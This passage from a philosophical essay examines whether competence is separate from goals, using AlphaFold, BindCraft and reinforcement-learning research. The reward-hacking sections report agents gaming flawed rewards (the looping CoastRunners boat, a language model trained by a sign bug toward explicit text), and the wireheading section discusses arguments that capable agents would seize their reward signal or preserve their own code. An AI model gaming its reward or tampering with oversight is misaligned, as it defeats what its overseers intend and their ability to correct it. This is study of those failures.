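AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) reports that several open models roughly match it on standard tests of proteins bound to small molecules. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, claims that its proprietary system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of that kind. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph) reports that DeepMind has meanwhile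 dissolved the team. In that article, John Moult, who co-founded CASP, says DeepMind picked the problem because it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes as they work.

### Why a loss is not a goal

AlphaFold's error fell during training because the training procedure adjusted the network's parameters to minimise it. This doesn't show that AlphaFold itself aims at accuracy. When a biologist submits a new protein, AlphaFold has no known structure to compare its prediction with, so it computes no loss and its parameters stay the same.

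This can't be the whole explanation, because a reinforcement learner also receives no rewards once its engineers stop training it, yet it may still play to win. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the difference in how the two kinds of system learned.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. A bird learns to peck at red pellets because some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and pecking in that state is rewarded. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action. Butlin objects that the account is too broad, because it would also count the outputs of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as actions. AlexNet learned to output "panda" because some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas. It has a function, as a heart does, but neither pursues anything.

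Butlin therefore adds a condition. An agent's learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and that it tends to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. His example is DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

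R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose an action earns nothing now but leads to a situation worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the action's current estimated value is 2. The error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises and DQN becomes more likely to take the action, solely because of where it leads.

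Supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer, does not train a system to influence its later inputs. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would not reward or penalize such an effect if there were one. Butlin does not discuss AlphaFold, but the same description fits it. Its prediction for one protein does not affect which protein it receives next, and training scores each prediction against a structure supplied as the correct answer.

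AlphaFold feeds its draft structure back into the same network several times, and Jumper and colleagues could read out 192 intermediate structures for a single protein. On a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the parts for many layers before settling on a structure. This looks a lot like searching for an answer, but the drafts are steps towards one prediction. Butlin discusses a similar case in translation software. Some programs compare many candidate sentences before they output one, but they do not choose it for its effect on the input they will receive next.

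An obvious objection to Butlin is that whether a system has a goal should depend on its behaviour, not its history. Suppose engineers record what a strong reinforcement learner does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy wins the same games, and an opponent would predict its moves in the same way, by supposing that it wants to win. On Dung's deflationary notion, it therefore has the same goal as the original. Butlin denies this, arguing that the usefulness of each move shaped the original's learning but explains only where the copy's training data came from. He also accepts that a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

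That is a serious problem for a theory when the question is what machines might do, because a faithful copy of a paperclip maximiser would make just as many paperclips as the original. So Butlin's argument probably goes too far as a claim about every supervised learner. AlphaFold, however, is not a copy of anything that pursues a goal. Assuming that it wants to get the structure right doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from knowing that its outputs are usually accurate. On Dung's account, a pocket calculator has no goals for the same reason. So although the two theories disagree about copies of agents, both imply that AlphaFold has no goals.

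### Having no goal and being able to have any

If AlphaFold has no goal, it supports the conclusion that great competence can exist without one. The orthogonality thesis is a different claim, which AlphaFold does not support.

The thesis requires that an agent could exist with each permitted goal, and a system with no goal is not an example of such an agent. On Bostrom's graph, AlphaFold has no position on the goal axis, and perhaps none on the intelligence axis either, because it does not look for means to an end. It may also be that any sufficiently intelligent system that pursues goals must end up with certain ones. AlphaFold would not be an exception to that rule, because it has no goals.

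If protein-structure predictors pursue nothing, they are evidence against the idea that competence at a hard intellectual task always comes with motives, for example that every very capable system will come to care about its own survival. They also fit Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but they are weak evidence for it. Hume's opponents mostly argue that beliefs about moral truths can motivate people, and hardly any of them would expect facts about proteins to do so.

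### How BindCraft supplies an aim

AlphaFold becomes more relevant when someone uses it to pursue a goal. BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, designs binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Biologists use binders as laboratory tools and as starting points for drugs. The developers write in *Behind the Paper* that AlphaFold2 had already proved good at picking out promising binders designed by other methods, so they wondered why they shouldn't use it to design binders directly.

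The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person chooses the target, and can also choose which part of its surface to bind and how long the binder should be.
2. BindCraft generates a random sequence of amino acids as the first candidate.
3. A version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins predicts how the candidate and the target would fit together, and how reliable that prediction is.
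4. BindCraft turns this into a score, and works backwards through the network to find which changes to the sequence would improve the score.
5. It makes those changes and returns to step 3.
6. Other programs refine and check the resulting designs before anyone makes them in a laboratory.

Working backwards through a network in this way is called backpropagation. DeepMind used it to adjust AlphaFold's network during training, whereas BindCraft leaves the network fixed and uses backpropagation to adjust the protein.

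*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which presents a rival design model, explains that methods of this type score a candidate by a weighted mixture of the predictor's confidence, the contacts between the two proteins, and predicted physical properties. For a candidate *x* and a target *T*, the score has this general form:

S(x, T) = w₁ · confidence(x, T) + w₂ · contacts(x, T) + w₃ · properties(x)

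*T* and the weights express what the designer wants. The values that the weights multiply reflect what AlphaFold learned about folding, and that knowledge stays the same whatever the designer wants. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (Prihoda, Ancona and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ovo, a design platform that includes BindCraft. To specify a binder in Ovo, a designer provides little more than the target's structure, a length and, optionally, a spot to bind.

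The designs often work. In the developers' first laboratory test, 7 of 9 candidates bound to PD-L1, a protein that matters in cancer treatment. For other proteins, including the gene-editing protein Cas9 and several allergens, the developers reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes a test of the unmodified program on a task it was not built for, designing much shorter chains. The program produced strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5, but none of its designs for PD-L1 detectably bound where that protein meets its natural partner.

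So the same predictor works for many targets, though not equally well. Some surfaces are hard to bind, and AlphaFold is much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences. As with misère games, the extra difficulty doesn't come from having the aim.

These aims are also quite similar, because each is to produce a protein that sticks to another protein. A harder test would reverse an aim that the designers cared about. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-design system produced harmful candidates when they reversed its toxicity criterion.

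### Whether the combination is an agent

It is more reasonable to say that BindCraft as a whole has a goal than that AlphaFold does. BindCraft starts from a different random sequence each time and repeatedly reaches high-scoring candidates, so an observer can usefully think of it as trying to raise the score. Butlin would still not call it an agent. He holds that planning with a model supplied by programmers is not enough for agency, because the planner learns nothing. For the same reason, he would not count the Nim program that searches every continuation as an agent.

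If BindCraft has a goal, that goal is a high score rather than a protein that binds. Its search uses AlphaFold's predictions, not laboratory results. Where the success rate is 10%, nine in ten tested designs met the program's criteria but not the designer's. The people running the experiment notice the difference and decide what to do about it.

A general language model can now do much of their work. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which people chose 16 targets and left the design decisions to two Claude models. The models received a protocol of about 16,000 words that explained how to run a design campaign but specified no binding site or sequence for any target. They read about each target, chose where to bind it, installed the design programs (including a version of BindCraft), scored the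 candidates with structure predictors, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. One target gave no usable measurements. Across the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and 14 targets had at least one binder.

This means-end reasoning is much broader than BindCraft's, and it transferred from target to target with the same instructions. But the aim still came from outside the models. Shanehsazzadeh measured how many proteins bound, and did not test whether the models would keep the aim after considering whether it was worth pursuing.

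The protein work is good evidence that knowledge of a subject can be separate from the aims it serves. AlphaFold's parameters contain a great deal about how proteins fold, and none of it had to change when a designer wanted something new. Researchers have formally studied how far this kind of reuse can go in reinforcement learning. In BindCraft, though, engineers created the separation by putting the knowledge in one component and the aim in another. The search can change the candidate but not the target, and AlphaFold does not represent any reason to prefer one binder over another. Someone who thinks that enough understanding would change an agent's goals has in mind an agent that can apply its knowledge to those goals, and BindCraft has no step at which that could happen.

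## What do reward-hacking agents show?

The reward in reinforcement learning, like BindCraft's score, is usually only a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. These agents look like better evidence for the orthogonality thesis than chess programs do, because they become excellent at something nobody meant them to do, but it is harder to say what they are pursuing.

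### The boat that never finishes its race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People who play it try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a reinforcement learner they trained on the score, which they had assumed would reflect how well it raced. The boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and circled there, timing its turns to knock them over just as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

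The boat's behavior is a counterexample to the idea that any agent that gets good enough at a task will come to serve the task's purpose. But nothing in the boat's training indicated that there was a race to win, so someone who thinks that intelligence improves goals can reply that the boat didn't do what its designers intended because it had no information about their intention.

The remedies Clark and Amodei suggest are consistent with that reply. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, receive occasional human feedback, or train on many racing games and infer that finishing the race usually matters. Each remedy would give the agent more information about what people want, rather than relying on it simply becoming more capable.

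### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how greater capability affects reward hacking. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they defined an intended reward and one or more flawed substitutes, with nine substitutes in all. They trained agents on the substitutes, then scored them by the intended reward.

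| Task | Flaw in the specified reward | Did the intended reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commuting time | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | gives health too little weight | no |
| Epidemic | ignores political cost | yes, suddenly |
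| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | no |
| Insulin | uses health risk instead of cost | yes |

The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations. The sudden falls came when networks were large enough to switch to a different strategy. When the reward was average speed, for example, small networks let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. Traffic on the main road then moved faster, but the people in the stopped cars were stuck on the ramp.

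Greater capability did not always lower the intended reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks steered better, survived longer and also earned more points in the ordinary game. The verdicts in the table can also depend on how long training lasts. When the training reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the intended reward rose at first but fell with further training.

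Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on which goal one takes as intended. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and at $0.32 per unit the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. That is a failure only for a patient who cares most about cost, and many patients would prefer the lower risk.

In these experiments, the more capable agents used their extra capability to pursue whatever the specified reward favoured, and the intended reward rose or fell depending on how it was related to the specified one. Being more capable did not make them pursue the intended reward. Like the boat, however, they had no information about it, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that understands what its designers want and has to decide whether to care.

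### A language model trained towards the worst text

A coding mistake in 2019 came close to a clean reversal of an aim. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a project in which people compared passages written by a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to increase this quantity:

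R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here *x* is the opening of a text and *y* is the model's continuation. The reward model supplies r. The other term penalizes the model for drifting from ordinary language. It compares the probability π that the model now gives the continuation with the probability ρ that it gave before this training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the penalty's sign, so the penalty still kept the model close to ordinary language. In effect, the training now increased −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

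The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

This is an accidental version of the swap that would train AlphaZero to get itself checkmated. The model used its command of language as readily for the reversed aim as for the original one. However, this is a single anecdote without measurements. The model had also already learned to write fluently from ordinary text, and the penalty preserved that ability while the aim changed.

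The same project had a subtler problem even when the sign was right. The model learned to summarise news articles mostly by copying whole sentences, and the raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of articles. The researchers had wanted real summaries, but copying kept the statements accurate, and raters could quickly check for copied text.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking as pursuing the specified reward beyond a range of reference behaviour and doing worse at the true objective. Laidlaw's method trades off the specified reward against staying close to the reference behaviour, much as the penalty in the 2019 project kept the model close to ordinary language. He reports that it outperformed existing methods in realistic reinforcement learning settings. If so, the human choice of reference behaviour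 restrained the agents, since greater skill at earning the reward was the source of the problem.

### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

The boat did what its reward function favoured, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

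The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Unlike the boat, it scored badly on the reward function it had been trained on.

The agent kept its skill because a program generated training levels with ever-changing layouts, so an agent that had memorised a sequence of jumps would have died. But the levels never varied in a way that separated going to the coin from going right, so both goals earned the same points in every level. Going right seems to have been easier to learn.

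When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was placed. *CoinRun* (2023) presents a learning algorithm whose agent learned to seek the coin by continuing to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any information about reward there. The reward function was the same in all these experiments, so it didn't by itself determine which goal an agent ended up with. That weakens the step in Dung's argument from the reward function to the agent's final goal.

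An agent that ignores the coin might have a different goal, or it might just be failing. Langosco and colleagues offer a way to tell. Take the agent's path through a level, τ, and ask which of two hypotheses predicts it better:

- p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is the probability of the path if the system is an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards.
- p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) is its probability if the system is a mere device following some fixed rule, averaged over possible rules.

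Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the system earns little reward in the new situation and p<sub>agt</sub> is higher on average. The researchers calculated both numbers for paths on a small grid. One path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Its negative log-probability (lower means a better prediction) was 14.1 on the agent hypothesis and 30 on the device hypothesis, so the path almost certainly came from an agent. Another path came from a policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Its figures were 72 and 69, so the probability that it was an agent was about 7%.

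This makes Dung's deflationary notion of a goal precise. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from the agent's behavior.

### Are these systems too simple to count?

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that a simple agent may behave like this, but thinks people read too much into such cases. He objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple systems, and that misgeneralisation becomes less likely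 as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game gives points for opened chests.

Thorstad's objection is strong against its target, the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to cause a catastrophe, but weaker as a defence of a necessary link between intelligence and goals. GPT-4o was reasoning about means. The question stated what the game rewarded, and GPT-4o correctly worked out that hoarding keys would not earn points. A paperclip maximiser could give the same answer. A model could also identify the goal its designers intended without having that goal, and its answer about a game is weak evidence of what it would do after training in one.

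Thorstad may be right that broad training makes misgeneralisation rarer. In CoinRun, broad training did this by ruling out goals other than reaching the coin, as one would expect if an agent's goals depend on what its training distinguishes. The researchers could presumably have used equally varied levels to train an agent to avoid coins. Language-model agents also hack rewards, so the behaviour isn't limited to simple agents.

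Still, the CoinRun agent had no concept of what its designers wanted and could not consider whether running to the right was worthwhile. So Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to treat it as a small-scale model of a reflective mind with a strange goal.

### Did the boat want points?

The behaviour of the CoastRunners boat fits several descriptions. People often say the agent wanted a high score, but it may instead have sought to hit targets, or merely learned to turn whenever the lagoon looked a certain way. Training would have strengthened all of these equally, because they all earned the same points in the lagoon.

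One could test whether the boat was pursuing points, pursuing targets or only repeating a habit by switching off further learning and making the targets worthless. If the boat kept hitting them, it was not pursuing points, or at least did not understand where points now came from. If it kept circling even after the targets were removed, it had only a habit. Clark and Amodei didn't report any such test. Whether the goal was points or targets matters little for the weak form of the thesis, since neither was the intended goal and the boat was very good at getting both. A habit would be a poorer example, because it isn't a goal in Dung's more demanding sense.

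Whether these agents value the reward itself matters more if we use them to predict what more capable agents would do. If reinforcement learning does produce agents that value the reward itself, a sufficiently capable one might notice that it can get more reward by taking control of whatever issues it than by doing its task. This is often called wireheading. An agent trained to collect coins and one trained to hit targets would then end up doing the same thing. Within this class of agents, intelligence would determine what they ultimately pursued.

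### The argument that able learners converge

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, develop this possibility with an idealised agent based on AIXI, which considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed. They add a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its own observations. A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of its observations, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can program the box to show it a reward of 1 forever.

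Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. The argument compares two values:

- Using the box is worth more than P × 1.
- Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box.

The first is greater than the second once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and possibly sooner.

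Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of this setting, the reward-maximiser has the same best strategy as an agent that cares only about preserving its own code, because it keeps receiving the maximum reward as long as it stays intact. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an agent learns its goal. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like. The agent might conclude that it should bring about such states, or that it should cause the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, so the agent has an incentive to interfere with how it receives its reward.

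This resembles the problem in CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand wall always appeared together. Researchers could separate those two by moving the coin. Separating a reward from the state of the world it stands for is much harder, because whatever people reward, the agent learns of their approval through the reward signal. A weak agent cannot tamper with the signal, so people cannot tell from its behaviour which conclusion it has drawn. If Cohen and colleagues are right, good behaviour in narrow systems is poor evidence of how more capable ones would behave.

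However, none of this shows that intelligence changes a final goal. Ring and Orseau define the reward-maximiser's utility as its reward, so it values the signal from the start, and greater ability only lets it discover the box. They also consider three other agents that differ from it only in what they value and how they weigh the future. Two of these, one seeking a particular observation and the other correct predictions, also use the box. The third values learning about its environment, and it avoids relying on the box because false observations would teach it nothing about the world outside. So an equally able agent with a different final goal behaves differently, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

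*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes another way to prevent reward hacking, which is to define the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its observations. Such an agent has no reason to deceive its own senses, just as people who care about their health and relationships don't want to swap them for constant stimulation. The agent does need an accurate model, but an agent without one would fail in simpler ways first, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

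The convergence argument therefore mainly casts doubt on using reward functions to give agents goals. If every capable reward-maximiser pursues its reward signal, engineers cannot give such agents different final goals by changing the reward function, and Dung's argument fails for superintelligent systems of that type. Systems with other designs could still have other goals.

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

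The AI researcher Alexander Turner rejects the premise that reinforcement learning produces agents that value reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, which he published in 2022, he argues that people misunderstand what reward does. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the network's settings θ change after an action *a* in situation *s* as follows:

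θ ← θ + α R ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a|s)

This update makes the action more likely in similar situations, in proportion to the reward R that followed, and α sets the size of the step. R affects how much the network changes, but the network need not observe, represent or predict R.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to want to press buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

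Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not particularly favour agents that care about reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always goes along with reward. If the rewarded object is also the only red one, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people care more about food and love than about maximising their number of descendants.

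CoinRun provides some support for him. Langosco and colleagues' system included a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right, away from where the estimates were highest, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. It was pursuing neither the reward nor the system's best estimate of it. But the policy doesn't use the critic when it acts, so this result is weak evidence about systems that choose actions by comparing predicted rewards.

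Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because it is defined as a reward-maximiser. He denies that real training produces agents more like AIXI as they become more capable. He is not persuaded by theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they typically require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. He concedes that if an agent already thinks about reward when it acts, training could strengthen those thoughts. He also concedes that training on very different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, might favour such thoughts, because reward is one of the few things the tasks have in common. Finally, he acknowledges that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model, which may have learned about reward from text before it receives any.

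How far his argument extends is still in dispute. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones do. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes a middle position in which reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, and the agent pursues the value itself. Such an agent could change its mind by reasoning, as someone wants a doughnut less after reading its calorie count. That would separate the goal from the signal in principle, but the agent would still have to work out what the signal is evidence of, and Cohen and colleagues think it will get this wrong.

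Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests testing directly whether an agent reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The boat never faced that choice, since it could only get points by playing the game. AlphaZero's search chooses moves by their predicted result, but it only covers legal moves, so changing the score is never among its options.

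## Can the same competence serve any goal?

A theorem can cover every reward function at once, unlike a list of trained systems. However, it holds only where its assumptions do, and mathematicians can prove such theorems only for environments much simpler than the real world.

### Exploring first and learning the goal later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides reinforcement learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores an unknown environment and records what happens, but receives no reward. In the second, the agent receives a reward function and has to work out a good policy from its records alone. The reward function can be anything, including one chosen to make the agent fail.

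The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is at most ε below the best possible. Jin and colleagues prove that there is an algorithm which, with probability at least 1 − p, finds ε-optimal policies for any number of reward functions after exploring for at most this many episodes:

c × [H⁵S²Aι / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³ / ε], where ι = log(SAH / (pε))

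Here c is a fixed constant. When ε is small the first term dominates, so halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exploration. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each time step, it learns policies for getting there, using an artificial reward of 1 for that state at that step and 0 for everything else.
2. It runs these policies in random order and records every transition.
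3. It counts the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
4. When a reward function arrives, it computes a good policy for the estimated environment.

The goal only matters in the last step. Some states are almost impossible to reach under any policy, so the agent can't learn much about them, but for the same reason they add almost nothing to its total reward. Its records of the other states are good enough to estimate the value of every policy under every reward function to within ε. A policy that is best in the estimated environment therefore can't be much worse than the best policy in the real one.

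Jin and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to be ready for every goal needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case, where S is the number of states. Learning to maximise one reward function known in advance takes on the order of SAH²/ε². With 100 states, preparing for every goal therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much exploration.

The theorem proves that, in these environments, every reward function has a competent agent and all these agents can share the same knowledge and planning method. BindCraft could only illustrate this. But the environments must be small enough to list in a table, and the agent must be able to start again after each episode. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) relaxes the size limit for environments that d features describe in a suitably simple way. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020)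 reports a bound for that approach of order d³H⁶/ε², which does not depend on the number of states.

### Separating predictions from values

Jin and colleagues' agent has to plan afresh for each reward function. An older idea, the successor representation, reduces part of that work to a single multiplication. It starts with a fixed policy. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, and r the list of rewards for being in each state. With γ again as the discount on later rewards, the values of the states are:

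V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I − γP)⁻¹r = Mr

M is the inverse of (I − γP), where I is the identity matrix. Each row of M gives the expected number of future visits to each state from one starting state, with later visits discounted.

Suppose a policy alternates between two states, and γ is 0.5. Starting from the first state, it visits that state now, two steps later, four steps later and so on, so its discounted visits add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.333. Its discounted visits to the other state add up to 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 0.667. So M has the rows (1.333, 0.667) and (0.667, 1.333). If only the first state is rewarded, r is (1, 0) and the values of the two states are 1.333 and 0.667. If being in the first state is punished instead, r is (−1, 0) and the values are −1.333 and −0.667. The predictions in M are the same for these two opposite goals.

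However, this M evaluates only the policy of alternating. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is. If it likes the first state, it should start there and stay, which is worth 2 instead of 1.333. If it dislikes the first state, it should leave and stay away, which is worth −1 instead of −1.333. The two goals therefore need different policies, and each policy has its own M.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, therefore learn predictions for a whole family of policies at once. Each policy has a label z, which is a list of d numbers. One network, F, summarises where policy z will go after taking action *a* in state *s*. Another, B, summarises how to reach a later state s′ and action a′. Training adjusts them, without any rewards, until the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′, a′) matches how often policy z will get from one to the other, relative to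 how common s′ and a′ are in the training data. When a reward function arrives, the agent does two things:

- It sets z to the average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over the training data.
- In each state, it takes the action for which F(s, a, z)ᵀz is largest.

The result is optimal if F and B are exact. With this choice of z, F(s, a, z)ᵀz equals the total reward that policy z will collect after taking action *a*. The policy takes the action for which this total is highest, so it cannot be improved. If F and B are slightly wrong, the loss of reward is at most proportional to their error.

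Engineers have since used this method to control bodies. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid that can pursue a new reward function without further training. It performed competitively with methods trained for specific tasks. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) did the same with a real humanoid robot in *BFM-Zero*. In simulation, the deployable version averaged 222 points on the reward tasks, compared with 299 for a version that had full information about its own body and no random variation in the physics.

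### One store of skill, or one for each goal?

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behaviour foundation model, the general name for such systems, as one that can produce near-optimal policies for any given reward function with little or no extra computation. The models people can actually train can't do this for every reward function. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need at least 10,000 dimensions, and a continuous one would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values for some reward functions can be wrong by any amount.

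Which goals the model serves poorly depends on what it has learned to represent. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the policy is optimal when the reward function is a weighted sum of the learned features. Touati and Ollivier point out that a reward uncorrelated with these features (B) produces a task vector z of zero. The agent then behaves as though every outcome were equally good.

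The humanoids have a further bias, because both teams steered training towards recorded human movements. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that without this steering, the method can collapse to a few policies that perform badly. Li and colleagues also penalised movements that might damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Their robot would presumably perform badly if asked to strain its joints as much as possible.

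So a limited set of skills cannot serve every goal equally well. But the orthogonality thesis allows different goals to need different agents. Engineers who know which goal they want can choose features and training data to suit it, as Touati and Ollivier recommend. These results therefore don't count against the weak form of the thesis. They don't count against the strong form either, because a person hired to control the same robot for the same purpose would also have to learn about the features that matter for that purpose.

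### Goals that rewards cannot express or teach

The theorems above cover every Markov reward function, meaning one in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that there are tasks that no such function can express.

Some goals can't be expressed as a separate reward for each action. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. We want it to press the same button both times, and we don't mind which. Call the rewards for left and right L₁ and R₁ in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ in the second. L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ would each have to be larger than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible because the two matching totals add up to the same amount as the two non-matching totals. Rewarding only the left button would get the agent to match, but it would also make the agent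 prefer left, which we did not want.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes another case, from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. Someone might still prefer one of them, just as they might prefer a night watchman who would raise the alarm in a fire, even if there is never a fire. But a reward based only on what actually happens cannot favour either policy.

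This limit does not affect either form of the thesis, because a reward function is only one way to specify a goal. In the button example, a reward function can express the goal if the second room's state includes which button was pressed first. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward functions used together can pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies. The limit does narrow the theorems about reward, which apply to any reward function but not to every goal.

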